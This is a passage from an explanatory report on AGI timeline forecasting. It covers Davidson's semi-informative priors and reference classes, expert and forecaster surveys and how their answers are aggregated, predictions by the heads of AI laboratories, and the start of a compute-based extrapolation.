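The resulting distribution over which trial will be the first to succeed is called *beta-geometric*. When v = 1 it has a simple form. The chance of success within the next m trials, after n failures, is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

With N = 2 and n = 70, the chance of success within m years is Laplace's m/(71 + m). Raising N to 300 changes this to m/(369 + m), which lowers the ten-year chance from 12.3% (10/81) to 2.6% (10/379).

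| First-trial probability | Chance of arrival in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Years until 10% | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% | 8 | 71 |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 19 | 169 |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 41 | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 119 | 1,069 |

If the first-trial probability is 1/300, seventy years without success make little difference, reducing the annual chance of AGI only to 1/370. A forecaster who started with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible would now be at 24%, compared with 95% if the first-trial probability were 1/2. Davidson therefore rejects the argument that AGI must be far off because people have been trying for so long. Anyone who gives a very low probability for the next decade on this kind of evidence alone must have expected, before the research began, that it would take many centuries.

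The number of virtual successes matters less, within a reasonable range. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first fifty years pass without success. The annual probability then falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with 0.1, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks the fall to 1/600 is too large and the fall to 1/105 too small, and recommends using between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

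### Choosing a reference class

The prior now depends on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
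| High-impact technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, of which few can be expected to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year | About 1/170 | Least |

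Davidson combines these figures without a formula, settling on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300. The central value implies a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years of trying.

Any event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and there is no rule for choosing the right one. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*, and it is severe here. Davidson chose these four classes because they yielded usable numbers, not because they were the most relevant, and describes all the arguments as fairly weak. The list of eleven technologies contains only successes, and the conservative reading is an attempt to correct for that. Even the most informative class, taken alone, allows values from 1/3000 to 1/50. These give a 0.3% and an 8% chance, respectively, of AGI in the ten years from the start of 2027.

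One check is to apply the same reasoning to other technologies. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced the work, pointed out that the prior should also hold for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. A forecaster who gives each of these a high first-trial probability will expect a stream of revolutions that history does not support. The second class in the table is meant to prevent this, although its numbers are also guesses. A better check would be to list the technologies that people in 1920 thought would matter and see how well the method would have predicted their arrival. Davidson suggested this but did not do it.

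The classes are also too vague to distinguish between definitions of human-level AI. "An ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build" fits HLMI, TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI equally well. A forecaster who relied on this class would probably give all three about the same date, although they could arrive many years apart.

### Choosing a starting date

Estimates from Laplace's rule depend heavily on the starting date. As of the end of 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if trials began in 1956. The chance is 7% if they began in 1800, with the industrial revolution, and 43% if they began in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable.

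A low first-trial probability makes the result much less sensitive to the start date. With 1/300, the probability is 4.2% for a start in 1956, 4.8% for 2000 and 2.3% for 1650, when philosophers were beginning to treat reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes only 44 real failures, which have little effect compared with the 299 imaginary ones. Moving it to 1650 adds 306 real failures but still cuts the probability by a little less than half.

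A sceptic could start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since the first societies. This cuts the probability to 0.2%, but it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the twentieth century, when technology was changing far faster. If each year is weighted in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the probability rises to about 3%.

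### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of research effort. The field had a handful of people in 1956 and has many thousands now, so a recent year ought to count for more than an early one.

The obvious remedy is to treat each researcher-year as a trial, but with Laplace's rule this gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reached a similar result from Gott's argument. If the number of people who wonder about the date of AGI grows exponentially, about half of everyone who ever wonders will do so during the last doubling before it arrives. Someone who is equally likely to be any of these people should therefore expect AGI within one doubling time, which is less than seven years at 11% growth a year.

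This is hard to accept. A forecaster who used the argument in 1980 and assumed the same growth rate would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 1987. As long as growth continues, the hazard rate never falls, so even a thousand years of failure would not lower the forecaster's probability of success in the next year.

Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as one trial. This definition builds in diminishing returns, because the hundredth researcher-year adds a bigger percentage than the ten-thousandth. It also follows from a standard economic model of research if each 1% improvement in the technology has the same chance of leading to AGI.

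The first-trial probability must then be converted from years to 1% increases in research. Davidson assumes that 1/300 a year suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so one year of AI research contains as many 1% increases as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 therefore count as 159 typical years, and the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about double the 4.2% from counting calendar years.

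The probability rises because faster growth multiplies the number of future trials but not the 299 imaginary failures. Under Laplace's rule, which has only one imaginary failure, the same conversion would barely change the probability, because past failures grow in the same proportion as future trials. The result, 40 / (1 + 159 + 40), is still 20%. Under that rule, counting effort raises the probability only if effort is about to grow faster than it did before.

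Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The estimates assume that spending on the largest training run will reach between $100 million and $100 billion by 2036, though companies passed the lower figure years ago. The central estimate is a 15% chance of human-level AI by 2036, partly because Davidson gives half the weight to a late starting date.

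| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with trials starting around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the largest computing run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036, as of the end of 2020. For an overall figure, Davidson gave each kind of trial a starting weight of 30%, gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI was likely before 2020. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical inputs gave 1% and 5%, and more aggressive ones gave 18% and 35%, so the median is after 2100 even with the aggressive inputs.

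Robin Hanson, an economist whom Open Philanthropy asked to comment, opens *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. His complaint is fair because, although the algebra is simple and nobody disputes it, the result depends on many judgments about growth rates, starting dates and weights.

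### Whether research is a series of trials

The model gives the highest probability to the first year, 1957, when nobody could have built AGI. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 explainer by the research group Epoch AI, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and called the approach useless.

Treating research as a series of identical trials is unrealistic, but it does not distort the result much once several decades have passed. Davidson's best answer to this objection is a version of the model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own prior. Early success is then very unlikely, so if the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at 25%, more of that chance must fall in the later decades. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9%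 with a hundred.

That answer works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Suppose a forecaster knew in 2020 that exactly three were missing, that they were independent, and that researchers had been working on all of them since 1956. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being achieved by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.8%. If only one were missing, the chance would be 20%. Knowing the number of missing achievements can therefore change the answer twenty-five-fold, but the method excludes this and all other facts about the state of the technology.

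Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who also reviewed the work, thought Davidson had paid too little attention to changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster has to recalculate after each one. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Halpern considered the final estimate as reasonable as any other single number but would not bet money on it, partly because there are surely relevant factors that nobody has thought of.

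Halpern objected mainly to using a single number. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half, though the two situations are very different. Halpern would keep a set of distributions, each with a weight, and choose the action that minimises the largest weighted regret.

Davidson's reply includes an example in which this would change a decision. Four of five equally weighted distributions imply that AGI is far away, and one implies that it is near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. The average value of investing is 3/5, so someone who maximises expected value will not invest. But the maximum regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so Halpern's rule favours investing. Davidson accepted that averaging the distributions suits only people who maximise expected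 value. This is a good reason to publish the range of 1% to 18% alongside the 8%, although it does not improve the estimate of the date.

### What the prior is still good for

Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do, to find out what the record of failure and the amount of effort imply before considering other evidence. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), reviewing forecasting models for Epoch AI, rated Davidson's method the best of those that take this kind of outside view. They also found that models using more specific evidence about AI gave earlier dates.

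Ignoring capabilities has become a bigger problem since 2021. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, mainly because fewer years would be left. AGI did not arrive, so the method now gives a lower probability for 2036 than it did when GPT-3 was the leading language model. Reasoning this way would be right for someone who had been in isolation since 1956, but not for someone who has seen what GPT-6 Astra can do.

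Davidson says that such a prior stops being useful once people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, or can see clear signs that a project is nearly finished. Fallenstein and Mennen had made a similar point by giving a distribution for a different date, when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains. They compare this to an aircraft starting to taxi towards the runway. It is debatable whether researchers have reached that point. Forecasters in 2026 have far more to measure than they did in 2013, but some expect TED-AI within about a year and others expect AGI decades from now, so they still disagree about how much work remains.

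A forecaster in late 2026 can still use the prior to work out how strong the other evidence must be. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of arrival in 2027 is 1 in 370. To reach the 35% to 65% that Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI before 2028, a forecaster needs evidence that is roughly 200 to 700 times as likely if TED-AI arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. A single impressive benchmark score is unlikely to be that strong, but some evidence can be. For example, a company's announcement of a launch date is often enough to overturn any prior about when a product will appear.

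The prior can also have a small weight in a mixture, where it mainly adds probability to late dates. Forecasts based on trends in computing power and AI abilities tend to predict human-level AI within a few decades. The years without success do not establish that those trends will continue all the way to human-level AI, and the prior leaves plenty of probability that they will not. The prior deserves very little weight for the next few years, where the evidence from actual systems is strongest.

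## Turning expert opinion into a distribution

An ignorance prior leaves out almost everything people know about AI. A forecaster can add some of that knowledge by asking AI researchers, or people with a good forecasting record, when they expect human-level AI. But each person gives only a few numbers, often in answer to differently worded questions. Combining those numbers into a single distribution requires several choices, some of which move the median by decades.

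### Surveys since 1972

In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 people working in or near AI when a computer would show adult human-level intelligence. Fewer than a third expected it within twenty years, almost a third expected it in about fifty, and the rest expected it later. According to *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a review by the research group AI Impacts, these answers conflict with the common belief that early predictions were shockingly optimistic.

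Later surveys usually ask each person for the dates by which they think arrival is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did this in 2011 at a conference on the impacts of machine intelligence, where 41% of the people they approached replied. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and leading AI researchers.

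These samples were small, and many respondents already had a special interest in human-level AI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues instead surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 researchers they contacted took part.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
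|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | – | 2022 | – |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Early 2020s | 2040–2050 | 2065–2093 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 259 | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | – |
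| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | – | 2060 | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 461 | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | – |

The ranges for Müller and Bostrom cover the four groups they surveyed. The respondents in the surveys by Grace and colleagues are those who answered the HLMI question.

The median date for HLMI moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates moved earlier by one year on average. The large shift in the HLMI date looks more like a change in researchers' general view of AI, because a reaction mainly to progress on particular problems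 would probably have made the two shifts closer in size.

Grace ran another round of the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon". The latest published results are still from 2023, so they predate three years of rapid progress and are a poor guide to what AI researchers believe now.

### How the wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities and asked for the date by which arrival would be that likely. They gave the other half three periods and asked for the probability of arrival within each. The two halves gave very different answers, though someone with settled beliefs should describe the same curve either way. Adamczewski (2024) lists the median replies for HLMI in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

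| Probability in the question | Median reply | Period in the question | Median reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

Half the researchers had to name the date by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and they put it twenty years away. The other half had to give the probability of HLMI within twenty years, and they put it at 30%. After curve-fitting, the 50% date is 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second, or about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces better forecasts, so they give the two equal weight, which yields the published date of 2047.

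Nobody has established the cause. Respondents may take the numbers in the question as a hint about what is reasonable. Doubt may also be harder to express as a date. Someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive can easily write "20%" next to "40 years", but has no ordinary answer when asked for the year when the probability reaches 90%. A few people wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. This raised the mean reply for the 90% date to about 457,000 years, though the median was 50 years. One "never" in every 220 replies would be enough to produce that mean.

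The gap between tasks (HLMI) and occupations (full automation of labour, or FAOL) is larger still, at 69 years in the 2023 survey. The FAOL date was also much later than the HLMI date in earlier surveys, by more than seventy years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Several explanations are possible besides the one already mentioned, that only the HLMI question ruled out major disruptions to science. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having given a late date for that occupation, they could hardly give an earlier one for all occupations. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines although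 the question was about feasibility. The occupations they named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and recommends combining the answers. Readers otherwise tend to pick one. Of the first twenty articles that Adamczewski found citing the 2023 results, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later FAOL date from the same survey.

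A third approach is to ask experts how far AI has already come. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. Most said 10% or less, which implies a total of at least 200 years if progress continues at the same rate. An advantage of this method is that it asks experts about something they have seen. But when Grace and colleagues used a version of it in 2023, the median projection for a respondent's own area was only 19 years. Hanson's result may therefore depend more on whom he asked, or when, than on the method.

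### From three answers to a curve

To compare the two halves of the sample, Grace and colleagues needed a full distribution for each respondent. They used the gamma distribution, whose density is

f(t) = tᵏ⁻¹ exp(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θᵏ)

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. For each respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers.

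Suppose a respondent gives the median dates of 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 matches these closely, reaching 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50. But a curve with two parameters can't pass through every possible set of three points, and some respondents' answers fit badly.

The definition of "closest" makes this worse. Grace and colleagues minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities, so a gap of five percentage points counts the same at 50% as at 99%. Near 0% or 100%, however, a small gap can be a large difference in belief. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave 90% after 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. This turned odds of nine to one into odds of about seven thousand to one. Adamczewski prefers to minimise the log loss,

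−Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

where p is the stated probability and q is the fitted one. This measure penalises false certainty much more heavily.

Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. More than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor, but most were acceptable, and averaging largely removed the errors.

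The method of combining the curves matters far more. For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of the respondents' probabilities. Taking the median instead gives a very different result when a few people are much more confident than the rest, as in the raw answers from the half of the sample that gave probabilities.

| Period | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
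| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 20 years | 35% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 40 years | 55% | 50% | – | – |
| 50 years | – | – | 25% | 10% |

The mean probability of full automation of labour within twenty years is six times the median, because most respondents thought it close to impossible but a minority thought it quite likely. At much later dates the mean falls below the median, because most respondents are nearly certain it will have happened by then and a few sceptics pull the mean down. Median curves are therefore steeper than mean curves and imply more confidence about the date.

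Averaging the years instead does not work, because dates have no upper limit and a few very late answers push every percentile far into the future. The median avoids this problem and gives the same curve whether taken across probabilities or across years.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
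| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski prefers the version in the last row. (The 50% date in the FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's own analysis and is six years earlier than the published one.) Including the FAOL answers accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073, because switching from the mean to the median barely changes the 50% date for HLMI. The switch does narrow the range between the 20% and 80% dates, which is 79 years in the first row and 55 in the last.

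Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement. For someone who wants a distribution to act on, the mean is easier to defend. If each respondent is equally likely to have the right beliefs, the mean of their probabilities is the probability of arrival. The median has no such interpretation. It also discards the minority who expect human-level AI very soon, and early arrival is the possibility that matters most to anyone preparing for it.

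Both methods hide how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave probabilities near 0% and another gave probabilities near 100%, so few researchers were close to the combined forecast of about 50%. The narrow band around the published curves shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. A larger sample would shrink it even if the researchers disagreed just as much.

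Some of this apparent disagreement arises because different people answered differently worded questions. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than divided.

### Forecasting panels and platforms

Panels of forecasters try to overcome some of these weaknesses by choosing people for their skill and giving them more time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts on AI and other dangers exchanged arguments over several months. Asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

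The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised that tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2026 AGI forecasts described earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's superforecasters earned that title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, and the rest through a public forecasting site. Panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote long explanations of their answers. The researchers who answered Grace's survey typically spent about 15 minutes on a much wider range of questions.

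The panel gave its dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought this 80% likely, so multiplying each of the panel's probabilities by 0.8 gives the overall chance.

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057.

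Multiplying two medians gives only an approximate result, because the medians may come from different people. An example with three hypothetical panellists shows how far off the result can be.

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own overall probabilities is 28.5%. The two figures would match if ranking the panellists by how confident they are that AGI will arrive gave the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That is probably roughly true for many panellists, but confirming it would require their individual answers.

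Another question in the same survey suggests that some experts expect AGI much earlier than the median dates. On average, LEAP experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts may expect AI to transform the world without meeting the demanding definition of AGI, but part of the difference is because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians.

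The median superforecaster on LEAP also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it does, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. In the 2022 tournament the figure was 21% by 2050. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but the probability by mid-century seems to have roughly doubled in four years, while the probability by 2100 hardly changed.

Grace and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, had a median of 2043 in 2023. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts whenever news breaks, so the site is more current than an occasional survey. They also choose which questions to answer, so people who follow AI closely are probably overrepresented.

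### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP has to ask questions that someone can eventually settle, and for vague events it often relies on the panel's future opinion. This led to a mistake in its first published results. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post from late 2025, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer.

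The panellists had predicted what share of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of the state of AI, not the probability that it would happen. The two numbers can be very different. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects every panellist to recognise it if it happens, would answer 23%. So would an expert who is certain that progress will be slower but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

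Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the error, which the pseudonymous blogger titotal described in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute then changed its report to describe the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each level of progress. Additional questions that can be scored would then separate people's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel.

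The AGI question of 2026 does not have this fault. A majority of the panel either will or will not agree that AGI exists, so an answer of 80% is a real probability. But the panel may not agree until after AGI arrives, so a forecaster who wants the date of AGI itself should move the LEAP dates somewhat earlier, though the size of the adjustment is a guess. The panel could also declare AGI too soon, but the definition is so demanding that late agreement seems more likely.

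### Dates from the heads of AI laboratories

The leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI much sooner than most surveyed researchers do. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as reported in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk had recently predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

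Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg gave new AGI forecasts in autumn 2026. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, or around 2028 to 2029. On 25 November, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to a report on Digg.

These statements are hard to combine with the surveys. Hassabis gave a range without saying how probable it was, so anyone who wants a curve has to invent the spread, as The Uncertain Future did for earlier remarks. Legg gave a probability, but for minimal AGI, which he defines as a system that can do the kinds of thinking most people can typically do. That threshold is well below LEAP's 90th-percentile professional, so Legg could expect minimal AGI in 2027 and still accept a date in the 2030s for a system that meets LEAP's threshold.

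The different thresholds probably don't explain the whole gap. The LEAP medians imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, twelve years after Legg's date. If the two forecasts differed only in their definitions, AI would have to take more than a decade to get from ordinary human competence to high professional competence. That is possible, but few people who expect ordinary competence in 2027 also expect the next step to take that long.

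Company leaders have reasons to name early dates, which attract investors and staff and make their work seem urgent. They also see unreleased models and internal results long before outsiders do. Legg's forecast is harder to dismiss as salesmanship than most, because Legg was already giving even odds for 2028 in a 2011 interview, before Google bought DeepMind. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while most other groups were too pessimistic. This short-range accuracy is some reason to listen to the leaders, but it is weaker evidence about when AI will master the last few kinds of work.

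News reports of expert opinion need similar care. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, describes experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, as AI speeds up AI research. Journalists naturally write about people who have changed their minds, so an article like this is evidence that some experts have changed their forecasts, but not of how many.

### Who answers, and how much they can know

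People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and volunteer for surveys about it. Like most people, they may also underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts warned of both problems in the early surveys, though it added that AGI researchers probably have the most relevant knowledge. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date was 2040 at the AGI conferences, 2048 at the philosophy conference and 2050 in the Greek association. These differences are small compared with the effects of question wording.

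Some groups are far more unusual. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch characterises them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their forecasts may be right, but they don't represent the opinion of the field.

Grace's survey is much better protected against this kind of bias, although only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. A reader of Grace's forum summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation. AI Impacts answers such criticisms by pointing out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered everyone $50, a payment that had raised the response rate in a trial. About 95% of those who started the survey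 finished it. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts cannot have dominated the sample.

The bias that AI Impacts could measure would make the published dates slightly too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than others did. Even if half of those invited were in this group, correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date less than a year earlier (0.5 × 0.16 × 11 = 0.88).

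People who thought AI would never amount to much mostly went into other fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting methods, lists this as a reason why surveys of AI researchers may lean towards optimism. Even if every researcher responded, such a survey would still leave out the people who chose other careers because they doubted AI.

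Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers would not show whether they can forecast the arrival of human-level AI. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters often meet both conditions. AI researchers meet them when they judge whether an experiment will work, but none has seen human-level AI arrive and learned which signs precede it.

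Superforecasters got their practice and feedback on questions about politics and world events that usually resolved within months. Their skill on those questions persisted over several years, which rules out luck. No one knows whether that skill carries over to a unique event decades away, and Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did.

Respondents cannot have had a firm distribution in mind if their forecast moves by seventeen years depending on whether they are asked for dates or probabilities. The wording can matter even more for unfamiliar risks. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Experts used to working with numbers may be less susceptible, but they still disagree widely about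 much narrower questions than the date of AGI. In 2025, a year before OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a quarter of LEAP experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave no more than 30%.

The average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate if the errors point in different directions, but not if everyone shares the same error, for example by relying on the same outdated impression of what AI can do. This is a serious worry for the 2023 survey and a smaller one for LEAP, whose spring forecasts came before GPT-6 Astra. As of late 2026, the LEAP figures are the better starting point because they are more recent, use one explicit definition and allow for the possibility that AGI won't arrive this century. They should be treated as a broad and probably somewhat late forecast. The middle half of the conditional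 distribution runs from 2039 to 2065, which is narrower than the full range of expert opinion.

Researchers are more reliable when they explain the progress they have already seen. Grace and colleagues asked them how much AI progress would have slowed over the previous decade if there had been only half as much of any one of five inputs: researchers' effort, data, funding, better algorithms and the fall in the cost of computing. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But they judged all five to be important, and their estimates varied widely. Unexpectedly many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question.

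## Extrapolating computing power to a date

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers judged that recent progress had depended more on cheaper computing than on any other input. If they are right, a forecaster can estimate how much computing it would take to train human-level AI and then work out when a developer will be able to afford it. The best-known forecast of this kind had a median of 2052 when it appeared in 2020. A similar calculation with newer growth rates gives about 2030.

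### From a requirement to a date

Let R be the amount of computation that it takes to train human-level AI, and C(t) the most that any developer can use in year t. The method assumes that human-level AI arrives as soon as someone can afford it:

P(arrival by year t) = P(R ≤ C(t))

The computation available is a product of three quantities:

C(t) = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

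An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The product of the first two terms is the number of operations a developer can buy. The third term, algorithmic efficiency, represents better algorithms as extra hardware. If a new way of filtering training data lets developers reach the same performance with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI calls the full product "effective compute". It is defined only relative to the algorithms of a base year, so R and C(t) must use the same base year.

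Because the three terms multiply, it is easier to work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If human-level AI needs d orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, arrival is d/g years away. If d has a standard deviation of s, the arrival date has a standard deviation of s/g years. With s = 3, this is 5 years when g = 0.6 (fourfold growth a year) and 15 years when g = 0.2 (1.6-fold growth a year). Two forecasters who are equally uncertain about the compute required can therefore have very different distributions over dates if one expects faster growth.

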